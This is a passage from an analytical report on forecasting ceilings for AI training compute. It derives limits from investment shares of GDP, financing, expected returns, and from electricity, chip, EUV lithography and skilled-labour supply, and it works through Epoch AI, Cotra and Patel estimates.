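A bigger difficulty is that these totals cover whole projects, while Cotra's ceiling applies to the compute for one training run. She estimates that the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the run, so a run that cost 1% of GDP would mean a project costing 2% to 10%. A project as large as Manhattan or Apollo would leave between 0.1% and 1.2% of GDP for the final run, so 1% is near the top of what the analogy supports.

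The government was the only customer for both projects, a point the Congressional Research Service stresses when comparing them with research on energy technology, which has to succeed in a market. Nobody expected the Moon landings to repay their cost. The limit on Apollo was what Congress would pay to beat the Soviet Union, and funding fell quickly once astronauts had landed. The wartime limit was looser. Congressional leaders let the army spend almost without restriction on the bomb, which ended up costing about fifteen times an early estimate of $148 million.

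Investors in AI mostly expect a return, so privately funded booms make a better comparison.

| | Main source of money | Highest yearly share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Government | 0.4% |
| Apollo | Government | 0.4% |
| Telecoms, 2000 | Private | 1.2% |
| Railways, late 1800s | Private | about 6% |
| Housing, 2005 | Private | 6.6% |

The telecoms and housing figures come from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing* (Slok, 2026). Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports technology analyst Paul Kedrosky's railway estimate and notes that telecoms were only part of the 1990s technology boom. Companies in other industries were also buying computers and software, so defining the boom more widely would give a higher peak.

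At the housing peak, private investors put more than sixteen times as large a share of GDP into housing as the government put into either megaproject. This suggests that investment expected to pay for itself can go well beyond 0.4% or 1% of GDP. It can also stop abruptly, as telecoms investment did after 2000, and Slok links that collapse to the recession that followed. The peak of a boom shows what investors spent in one year, which may be more than they could have kept spending.

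Willison (2025) quotes Kedrosky's objection to comparing AI data centres with railways, which is that railways lasted for a century, whereas data centres need new hardware frequently. If investors put 2% of GDP a year into assets that last five years, the assets in use at any time will have cost 10% of a year's GDP, and keeping them at that level takes the full 2% every year. If the assets lasted 50 years, the same yearly investment would eventually support ten times as much. Anyone who bases a ceiling on railways is therefore assuming that investors will keep paying for replacements at a rate that railway investors never had to sustain.

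### How large a national project could be

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) apply the megaproject shares of GDP to a hypothetical US government AI project. At 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak, it would spend $122 billion a year. At 0.8%, the peak for all of NASA rather than for Apollo alone, it would spend $244 billion.

They then calculate how much computing the larger budget would buy over three years. They assume that 80% of the money is spent on hardware, that chips improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, and that the training run lasts 100 days and uses 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. This gives a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A second estimate, based on the trend in sales by the chip designer Nvidia, is that the project would have 27 million H100-equivalents and could do a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline figure is 2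 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 400 times the largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary.

Much of this gain would come from pooling chips that companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho project that ordinary hardware spending in the United States would average about $230 billion a year, nearly as much as the project's budget. They estimate that pooling alone would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five. The project's budget is also a poor ceiling for the industry, since private investment in the United States is now more than twice as large.

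The budget is a yearly investment, and the run it supports costs far less. Investing $244 billion a year for three years comes to $732 billion. If the equipment lasts four years, a 100-day run uses up about 7% of its life, so the run's amortised cost is $50 billion, or 0.15% of US GDP.

The same conversion shows how much equipment a developer would need to reach Cotra's ceiling. Her 1% is an amortised cost, because she priced compute at rental rates. Ignoring electricity and other running costs, a 100-day run costing 1% of today's US GDP, or $330 billion, would need equipment worth about $4.8 trillion, nearly 15% of GDP. A year-long run at the same cost would need only $1.3 trillion of equipment, but developers may not want to wait that long. Hadshar quotes a forecasting team who thought there was general agreement that runs of more than a few months are unwise, and who suggested that this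 could limit how much a single run costs.

### Deriving a ceiling from expected returns

A forecaster can base a ceiling on how much AI spending would be worthwhile, rather than on history. *GATE*, the economic model of automation whose saturation functions appeared earlier, does this. It assumes a planner who divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime. The planner invests heavily before AI has earned anything because automation eventually produces so much. In the model, the best level of investment may exceed 10% of world output, which Epoch AI described in March 2025 as about a 50-fold increase.

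With the default settings, the planner puts 20% of world output into AI immediately, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions. It attributes such results to the model's simplifying assumptions that every task can eventually be automated and that AI can replace human labour in every task without robots or other equipment.

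The planner also differs from any real investor, because it counts every benefit to society. A company receives only part of the value it creates, and it may fail. A rough limit on what a company would pay is

break-even spending = p × s × V

where p is the probability of success, s is the share of the value that the company captures, and V is the present value of the benefits. For illustration, suppose success would raise world output by 10%, or $12 trillion a year, for ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, V is about $74 trillion.

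| Probability of success | Share captured | Break-even spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | $150 billion |
| 20% | 5% | $740 billion |
| 50% | 10% | $3.7 trillion |
| 20% | 100% | $15 trillion |

The last row shows a planner who captures all the benefits. Spending in that row is 12% of GWP, which is within *GATE*'s range. Most of the gap between *GATE* and actual spending could therefore come from uncertainty and from benefits that go to customers and competitors. *GATE* has optional settings for both, and a forecaster who uses it to set a ceiling should turn them on.

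The first three rows differ by a factor of 25, although none of their inputs is absurd. The method is too sensitive to its inputs to produce a ceiling on its own, but it shows what someone would have to believe to set a high one. Break-even spending is also more than a company should choose to spend, because the expected return on another dollar normally falls below a dollar before total spending reaches break-even.

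Cotra recognised that her 1% lacked this kind of support. Some critics told her a trillion-dollar run was implausible, while others said transformative AI would justify spending far more. She told Filan that her estimate assumes people believe they have a good chance of building something extraordinary. To improve it, she would model a company's incentives directly, including the profit it would capture, the loans it could get and how much doubt would remain. She also expected people to be quite risk-averse with such large sums, which would put the real limit below the break-even figure.

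### What companies can finance

Even a profitable project needs funding. According to Fortune (2026), investors were long reassured that large technology companies, unlike nineteenth-century railway builders, were paying for much of the AI boom out of profits. Investors are less reassured now that capital expenditure at the big cloud companies has caught up with their operating cash flow.

A financing ceiling for the industry can start from that cash. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies generate $750 billion in operating cash in 2026, that this grows by 15% a year, and that lenders and shareholders will add at most half as much again. The ceiling is then $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2030. If investment starts at $750 billion and grows 70% a year, it reaches the ceiling after about a year, after which it can grow by only 15% a year. If lenders and shareholders doubled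 their contribution, matching the companies' own cash, investment would reach the ceiling only nine months later. Over a decade, the growth of operating cash matters much more than the size of that contribution, and it depends largely on how much the companies earn from AI.

The forecaster can also derive a ceiling from the revenue that investment requires. If equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, each dollar invested has to bring in about 26 cents a year after running costs. When investment is constant, five years' worth of equipment is in use at once, so yearly income after running costs has to be about 1.3 times yearly investment. To sustain investment of 10% of GWP a year, AI owners would therefore have to earn 13% of GWP. If they could earn only 2% of GWP, sustained investment could not exceed about 1.5%.

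This requirement is much lower while investment is growing fast. At 70% annual growth, earlier purchases were small compared with current ones, so income only needs to be 35% of the current year's investment. If growth stopped, the requirement would rise to 132% of yearly investment within five years. Income that easily meets the requirement during a boom may therefore be too low to sustain the same spending afterwards. For forecasts beyond the next few years, the constant-investment figure is the safer basis for a ceiling.

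Financing limits for a single project should be treated separately from limits on annual spending, because a company can use its cash reserves and borrowing capacity only once. Cotra's figures imply that a company with $100 billion in cash and $500 billion in new debt could spend $600 billion in total, or $200 billion a year for three years. Repeating that would require new income. A ceiling of 1% of GDP is a much stronger assumption, because it allows that much spending every year.

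### Spending in late 2026

*AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expects $800 billion of spending on AI and data centres worldwide in 2026, more than 80% of it in the United States. This makes US investment about 2% of US GDP, five times the share of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme in their peak years. According to the economics newsletter Apricitas, the AI boom is also far larger than either project as a share of the economy.

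The next table sets this beside figures given earlier, using $33 trillion for US GDP and $120 trillion for GWP.

| Spending in 2026 | What it measures | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive known run, hundreds of millions of dollars | Cost of one run | below 0.003% | below 0.001% |
| OpenAI's compute commitment, $50 billion | One company's yearly compute spending | 0.15% | 0.04% |
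| Guidance from four cloud companies, about $730 billion | Industry's yearly investment | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| TS Lombard's world total, $800 billion | Industry's yearly investment | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| TrendForce's nine companies, $957 billion | Industry's yearly investment | 2.9% | 0.8% |

The shares of US GDP in the last three rows are higher than TS Lombard's 2% because they divide spending in several countries by US output alone. The usual figure of "about 3%" is calculated the same way. It is a convenient measure of scale, but a ceiling on US investment should count only US spending. For world investment, GWP is the better denominator.

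Published figures also differ in what they include. Company accounts include spending on offices, warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI avoids some of this by using national statistics to count data-centre construction, networking equipment, and spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend. That method can still include some growth in computer purchases unrelated to AI. Kedrosky, in the passage that Willison quotes, mentions an estimate of about 2% of GDP for 2025 that includes a multiplier, an allowance for knock-on effects in the rest of the economy. His own estimate of spending alone was 1.2%. A forecaster who started from the multiplied figure would overestimate how close spending was to its ceiling.

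The largest training run still costs far less than Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP. US AI investment, at about $650 billion, has already passed the telecoms peak but could triple before matching the railway peak. World AI investment could grow 15-fold before reaching 10% of gross world product. At the illustrative growth rate of 70% a year, US investment would reach the railway peak in about two years, and world investment would reach 10% of gross world product in about five.

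Market forecasts already imply a ceiling on spending for the next few years. According to Slok, the consensus is that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure will rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to roughly 3% in every year from 2027 to 2029. At a constant share of GDP, investment grows only about as fast as the economy after 2027. A forecaster who extends the recent growth rate to 2029 therefore disagrees with the consensus and should explain where the extra money would come from.

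### Writing down a spending ceiling

For a ceiling to be usable, the forecaster has to state what quantity it limits, who pays, when it applies, what share of which economy it allows, and why. The forecaster should choose the quantity before looking for a share, because most historical shares describe yearly investment, while most forecasting models need the cost of one training run.

The conversion is simple if equipment purchases are roughly constant. The equipment that the industry uses up in a year then costs about as much as the equipment it buys, so

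share for one run = industry's share × developer's fraction × fraction of its chips in the run × (days ÷ 365)

Suppose, for illustration, that industry investment in the United States can reach 4% of GDP by 2032, between the telecoms and railway peaks. The leading developer has a quarter of the resulting capacity and uses half its chips for a 100-day run. The ceiling on the run is 4% × 0.25 × 0.5 × 100/365, or 0.14% of US GDP. With 3% growth, US GDP is $39 trillion in 2032 and the ceiling is $54 billion. The forecaster's entry would look like this:

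| | |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Amortised compute cost of the largest single training run, in 2026 dollars |
| Payer | One US developer, with money from investors who expect a return |
| Date | 2032, then rising with US GDP |
| Share | 0.14% of US GDP, with an 80% interval from 0.04% to 0.45% |
| Reason | Industry investment stays below the railway peak, and one developer uses an eighth of capacity for 100 days |

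The interval assumes that the industry's share, the developer's fraction and the length of the run are independent, and that each has an 80% interval from half to twice its central value. In dollars, the interval runs from $16 billion to $180 billion. The Direct Approach model's interval starts at about the same amount but extends to $1.7 trillion.

The formula also works in reverse to test someone else's ceiling. If one run could cost 1% of US GDP and the other assumptions stayed the same, the industry would have to invest 29% of US GDP a year. Anyone defending a 1% ceiling would need to argue for a longer run, a more concentrated industry or an economy that AI had already transformed.

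In the earlier illustration, where the largest run costs $1 billion in 2026 and its cost grows 2.5-fold a year, the cost reaches a ceiling of 0.14% in 2030, about two years before it would reach a ceiling of 1%. If the government pooled the industry's chips, both the payer and the developer's share of capacity would change. Giving one project all of the capacity instead of a quarter would raise the ceiling fourfold, to about $220 billion in 2032, and the cost would reach it about a year and a half later.

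## Deriving ceilings from electricity and chip supply

A developer with unlimited money would still need electricity and chips, and the world can only supply so much of either by a given date. A forecaster can turn that supply into a ceiling on training compute by multiplying five numbers:

largest run = supply × AI's share × one run's share × FLOP per second per unit of supply × duration

The supply can be gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity or a number of chips. One gigawatt can power about a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

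The standard example of this method is *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study in which Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade.

### The calculation in full

Epoch AI's estimate for electricity starts with all US data centres, which had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year, in line with forecasts from utilities and analysts, would bring this to about 90 GW in 2030. Websites, cloud computing and other ordinary services would use about 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the most capacity would control a third of the 30 GW and could put 80% of its share into one training run.

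To convert the resulting 8 GW into FLOP, the forecaster needs to know how much computing a watt supports. An H100 chip uses 1,700 watts, including cooling, networking and other overheads, and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, and training runs to last three times as long as the 72 days Meta spent training its Llama 3.1 model. The published figures for Llama imply that its chips achieved about 40% of their peak speed.

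| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US data-centre capacity in 2030 | 40 GW × 1.15⁶ | 90 GW |
| Capacity left for AI | minus 60 GW | 30 GW |
| Largest company's capacity | × 33% | 10 GW |
| Capacity for one run | × 80% | 8 GW |
| H100s that this could power | ÷ 1,700 W | 4.7 million |
| Peak speed with 2030 efficiency | × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 4 | 3.8 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Speed achieved | × 40% | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP per second |
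| Total over 216 days | × 1.87 × 10⁷ seconds | 2.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The second step is the most fragile because it subtracts one large number from another, so a small change in the assumed growth of total data-centre capacity can change the ceiling a lot. If total capacity grew by 15% a year, AI would have 30 GW. At 20% it would have 60 GW, and at 10% only about 11 GW.

One run's share of AI capacity is also hard to choose. A developer that has 33% of the world's AI capacity and gives 80% of it to one run would be using 26% of the total. Epoch AI based the 33% on Google's share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024. It later reported that OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025, which is about 6% of the world's total. If the run used only 2.5% of AI capacity, as leading runs have so far, the estimate would fall to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For a ceiling, 26% is defensible because a ceiling describes what a developer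 could do if it gave one run priority over nearly everything else. A forecaster who expects developers to keep dividing their chips as they do now should use a lower share.

### Four limits on a training run in 2030

Epoch AI made similar estimates for chips, training data and latency. The table gives its range for the largest training run that each would allow.

| Limit | Available for one run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
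|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study included data because larger models need more of it to make good use of their compute, and the stock of human-made text, images and video grows slowly. It also included latency, the unavoidable delay in moving results between chips, because each step of training depends on the one before and there are many steps. Past a certain size, a training run could not finish in a reasonable time however many chips it used.

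Taking all four limits together, Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. The trend led to almost exactly the same figure, since the largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and six years of fourfold annual growth would multiply that by 4,096. The study therefore found no ceiling that would stop the trend before 2030, but its estimate left little room for faster growth.

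Power would limit growth first, followed by chips. However, Epoch AI thought power "may be more malleable", because many companies can build power stations and the United States has expanded its supply by 100 GW before. Epoch AI also made its power estimate deliberately conservative by assuming that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were already forecasting, even if AI developers offered to pay for more.

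The computer model behind these ranges links some of its inputs. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, since anyone who invests heavily in chips will want electricity to run them. Without this correlation, too many simulations would have plenty of chips but too little power for them. The model also makes training runs last longer in simulations where chips improve slowly.

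### Electricity in 2026

AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, which suggests that the US share was a little over 20 GW.

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel expected the United States to add another 20 GW or so during 2026. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres and chip factories. His figure counts only the power that servers draw, so the electricity supply has to be 20% to 30% larger to cover cooling and losses. According to the 2024 study, data centres in general consume 40% to 60% of their capacity on average. Confusing these measures can change a ceiling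 by a factor of two.

According to Epoch AI, the record for data center power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, as relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions, put the power record at 1.1 GW at New Carlisle, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic. By November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest.

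Starting from 1.1 GW in May 2026, the power trend would reach 5 GW in March 2028 and 10 GW in early 2029. According to the 2024 study, a single site or local grid was unlikely to supply more than 10 GW by 2030, so a ceiling on single-site training would bind around early 2029. Stargate, OpenAI's programme of US data centres, is on course for more than 9 GW by 2029, but it is spread over seven sites, and only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026.

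Patel puts data centres of all kinds at 3% to 4% of US grid power, rising to 10% by 2028. That 10% could mean 48 GW of average consumption or 120 GW of capacity, because US power stations produced 477 GW on average in 2023 and had about 1,200 GW of capacity. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected AI alone to need 50 GW in the United States by the end of 2027 and described this as about 3.5% of US capacity. The same 50 GW would be more than 10% of average output in 2023.

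Local opposition, including from other electricity users and suppliers, can lower a power ceiling by making sites unavailable or delaying their permits. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania data centre, two utilities sought to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided grid costs that everyone else shared. Wholesale prices have since risen in PJM, the regional grid that serves New Carlisle, which gives people a reason to object even to data centres far from their homes. Patel acknowledges that air-pollution permits are a problem and that Elon Musk's company faced regulatory trouble in Memphis, but he expects developers to go to places such as rural Texas, Wyoming and New Mexico instead.

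The effect on a forecast depends on whether developers find those other sites. Suppose opposition permanently removed a fifth of the power available for AI. The ceiling would fall by 0.10 OOM, and a trend growing fivefold a year would reach it about seven weeks earlier. Opposition would have to block most new sites nationwide to shift the date by a year.

### Packaging, memory and wafers

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most AI processors, printing them on silicon discs called wafers. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips that can feed data to the processor very quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory. The slowest of these steps to expand determines how many AI chips the world can make.

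In 2024, packaging and memory limited the supply of AI chips. Wafers were not scarce, as the H100s expected that year needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chip. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year, and forecasts for high-bandwidth memory were similar. Epoch AI therefore assumed that chip production would grow by between 30% and 100% a year. Its median projection was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single training run in 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

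Dean's forecast, written for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, used the same approach over a shorter period. Packaging and memory limited growth in chip production to 1.65 times a year, and better designs made each unit of chip area 1.35 times as fast. Together, these give growth of about 2.2 times a year, which would raise the world total from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. After that, Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow production growth to about 1.25 times a year.

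His estimates for 2025 show how large the error can be when converting chips into gigawatts. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 16 million running and 20 million sold. But he projected only 15 GW of power, half of Epoch AI's figure, because he assumed each unit of computing would need much less electricity. A forecaster who compares a chip ceiling with a power ceiling should check the watts per chip before deciding which one binds.

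### Counting lithography machines

Patel expects extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to be the scarcest input by 2028 or 2029. These machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest details on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs $300 million to $400 million. Patel uses the number of machines to calculate how many AI chips the world could produce.

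One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced processors, 6,000 of an older type and 170,000 of memory. Each of the most advanced wafers goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles roughly 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time, so in a year it can make

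75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 591,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 machines for each gigawatt of chips per year, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, whereas a finished one-gigawatt data centre costs around $50 billion.

Chip factories already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML can make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, which would bring the total to about 700 by around 2030. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of yearly output, 700 machines could produce 200 GW of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that output.

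The 200 GW is yearly production, so a forecaster has to add up production year by year before comparing it with the total capacity in use. If deliveries rise steadily from 70 machines in 2026 to 100 in 2030, and only machines in place at the start of each year count, the maximum total output from 2026 to 2031 is between 776 and 862 GW. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, gives a similar range of 780 to 870 GW.

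The largest uncertainty is how much of the EUV machines' capacity goes to AI. Enverus, an energy-data company, estimated in June 2026 that AI used 20% to 25% of EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30% by 2030. At 30%, Patel's 200 GW a year would fall to 60 GW a year.

Enverus itself forecasts only 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. Much of this gap may arise because Enverus counts only the power drawn by the chips themselves. Its 2023 figure of 1.2 GW is close to what the chips in Dean's 2 million H100-equivalents for that year would draw at 700 watts each. Chips account for about 40% of the power that an AI data centre uses, so 25 GW of them would need data centres of around 60 GW, or about 50 GW measured at the servers. If so, Enverus and Patel nearly agree once Patel's figure is adjusted for AI's share.

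More or better machines would raise the ceiling. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter, says ASML now plans about 30% more EUV capacity in 2027. From a base of 70, that would mean 91 machines instead of the 80 Patel expected, and the extra 11 would be enough for another 3 GW of chips a year. If ASML kept growing at 30%, there would be about 900 machines by the end of 2030 and the ceiling would be about 260 GW a year. Patel also didn't account for machines getting faster, which could matter as much.

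But the lithography machines also need factories to house them. At 61,000 processor wafers per gigawatt, 200 GW would take about 12 million wafers a year. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could make 2.2 million a year in early 2024, and the study's fastest growth rate of 20% a year would bring that to 6.6 million in 2030. Even if AI used every wafer, that would be enough for only 108 GW. Unless TSMC and its competitors build factories faster than that, they won't have room for some of the machines in Patel's calculation.

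### Forecasts of total capacity

Europe 2031 expects AI capacity to reach about 370 GW worldwide by 2031, up from 30 GW at the start of 2026. It expects growth to slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times in 2031, mainly because of lithography. Adding 340 GW in six years would take about 42% of everything the EUV machines could produce. If AI's share of the machines stayed at 30%, the total would be about 275 GW. Both figures leave out chips that wear out before 2031, so actual production would have to be higher.

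This forecast builds on the AI Futures Project's work. According to an earlier draft, Europe 2031 took the project's updated estimate of 300 GW by 2030 and extended it by a year with a logistic curve. The project's April 2025 estimate for 2030 had been 435 GW, so the update lowered it by nearly a third. A reviewer who sees both forecasts in a report should count them as roughly one piece of evidence.

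The 300 GW is ten times the 30 GW that the 2024 study left for AI. Using it in the calculation that began with US electricity, with the same shares, efficiency and duration, gives a largest run in 2030 of 2.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A run that uses only 2.5% of capacity is about 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The current trend falls between these. The largest run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and fivefold annual growth would bring that to 7 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. Such a run would need about 6.5% of the world's AI capacity, or 20 GW for 216 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs of 2030. Chip supply will therefore stop the trend before 2031 only if developers don't increase the share of their chips that they give to a single run.

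### Skilled labour

A chip ceiling for the 2030s cannot rely on announced factories or ASML's current plans. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a 2025 workshop paper, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue that shortages of the skilled people needed to expand the industry make it unlikely that manufacturing alone will provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative computing capacity by 2034.

This is a very high ceiling. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could perform about 10³⁰ 8-bit operations in a year at full speed. If that capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the world's AI chips could perform just under 10³⁴ FLOP in total through 2034, less than a hundredth of the 10³⁶ limit. Capacity would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year for the total to reach the limit. The ceiling is therefore useful for checking scenarios in which chip production accelerates enormously,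 perhaps because AI is running the factories, but it does not limit a forecast that extends current growth.

There is good evidence that skilled workers are scarce. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reported that TSMC postponed production at its Arizona factory in 2023 for lack of them. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* adds that AI companies now compete with chip-makers for the same engineers. The shortage is most severe in lithography. Carl Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors for EUV machines. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them, and their skills take years to learn.

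It is less clear how much AI could help. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that advanced chip production grows by 14% a year and that human-level AI would raise this only to 17% or 18%. Over ten years, production would grow roughly fivefold instead of 3.7-fold. The author calls the estimate a guess, but has more than three years' experience of deploying AI in chip factories. These rates count chips and exclude improvements in the speed of each chip.

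### Why the first constraint changed

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to become a constraint before chips did. By December 2025 it was arguing in its newsletter that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think", and in March 2026 Patel said the main constraint was moving back to chips. Companies had found more electricity than the earlier forecasts allowed for, and AI had used up much of the spare capacity in chip manufacturing.

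In the 2024 study's central path, AI had 30 GW of power in the United States by 2030. The country had more than 20 GW by the end of 2025, and if Patel's 20 GW arrived in 2026, it would pass 30 GW four years early. Developers could afford this because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. In Patel's example, doubling the price of power raises the cost of an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. Epoch AI had already calculated that building gas plants for all the chips would add around 20% to hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030 as chips used more power per dollar.

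Meanwhile, chip factories had less capacity left to shift to AI. When AI used a tiny share of the world's advanced wafers, AI chip production could grow quickly by taking wafers from phones and laptops. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimated that Nvidia's chips took about 0.5% of those wafers and that moving the rest to AI could raise production about 100-fold. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated a possible tenfold gain over its own projection for 2030. AI chips now account for 20% to 25% of EUV passes, so taking all the rest would raise output only four- or fivefold. By Patel's figures, 20 gigawatts of Rubin chips would need 1.2 million processor wafers, more than half of what TSMC could make in early 2024.

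Higher prices also do less to increase chip supply. Patel says that ASML and its suppliers have been reluctant to expand because of earlier booms and busts, and that they could not expand quickly even if they wanted to. Memory companies lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so Patel expects factory space to be the main limit on chips in 2026 and 2027, and lithography to be the main limit after that. Enverus names packaging as the main near-term bottleneck.

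Some analysts still see power as the main constraint. In a teaching model from a Stanford course, data-centre power lags behind TSMC's expansion in 2025 and 2026. The chip forecasts also imply high demand for electricity. If the world has 300 GW of AI capacity in 2030 and 70% of it is in the United States, the country needs about 190 GW more than it had at the end of 2025, or 38 GW a year. During the gas-building boom of 2000 to 2010, it added an average of only 25 GW of gas capacity a year. Labour could also be a constraint. The interviewer notes that a 1.2 GW site in Texas employed about 5,000 people, so building 100 GW at once would take around 400,000. Patel agrees that labour is a "humongous constraint" but expects factories in Asia to build more of each data centre in advance.

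The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a middle position, judging chip limits significant but unlikely to keep the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, as long as investment continues. Forecasting with only the electricity ceiling or only the chip ceiling is risky, because if either industry expands faster than expected, the other becomes the limit.

### Ways round the power limit

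Data centres can generate their own electricity instead of waiting for a grid connection. Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment, including turbines, ship engines and fuel cells, and says data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them. Patel expects each main type to provide tens of gigawatts by 2030. Patel also expects data centres to generate their own power for about half of new capacity. Some of this equipment costs $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for the most efficient gas plants.

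In the calculation for 2030, every extra 10 GW of power for AI adds about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP to the largest training run. An extra 100 GW of on-site generation would raise the power ceiling from 2.8 × 10²⁹ to 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, if there were enough chips to use it.

The existing grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it for the hottest days. Patel estimates that batteries and power stations that run only when needed could cover those peaks and free about 20% of the US grid, or 200 GW. This is the largest single addition anyone in this debate proposes, and it depends as much on regulators as on equipment.

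Spreading a training run over several sites lets it use power from all of them, though it doesn't increase the total supply. Epoch AI estimated that a single site could provide 1 to 5 GW in 2030, and a network of sites 2 to 45 GW. In October 2025 it described a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

The sites have to exchange model updates throughout the run. Around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, signal delay adds about 0.11 seconds to each exchange, which still allows 240 million exchanges in 300 days and a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Bandwidth is a tighter limit than delay. A link using one current network switch would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but Epoch AI expected connections 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, enough for at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For most forecasts, the ceiling should therefore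 apply to a developer's whole network rather than its largest site.

Patel thinks orbital data centres will add nothing useful this decade because they need the same scarce chips as those on the ground, though Musk has talked of adding 100 GW a year in space. Testing chips on the ground, launching them and restarting them might take six months, a tenth of a five-year working life. About 15% of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips also need repair or replacement after installation, which is much harder in orbit. Energy makes up only 10% to 15% of a cluster's cost, so the almost free solar power in orbit would barely make up for the lost time.

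### Ways round the chip limit

Phones and laptops still use a large share of the world's advanced chips, and AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for them. If all 700 EUV machines are in use around 2030, each ten percentage points of their output that shifts to AI would add 20 GW of AI chips a year. Raising AI's share from 30% to 60% would double the supply of AI chips and raise the ceiling by 0.3 OOM.

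Memory is already moving in this direction. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, as memory prices push up the cost of cheaper models. Every million memory wafers freed would supply about 6 GW of Rubin chips. But halving phone sales frees less than half of the memory phones use, because the cheap models that disappear contain the least. High-bandwidth memory also needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit.

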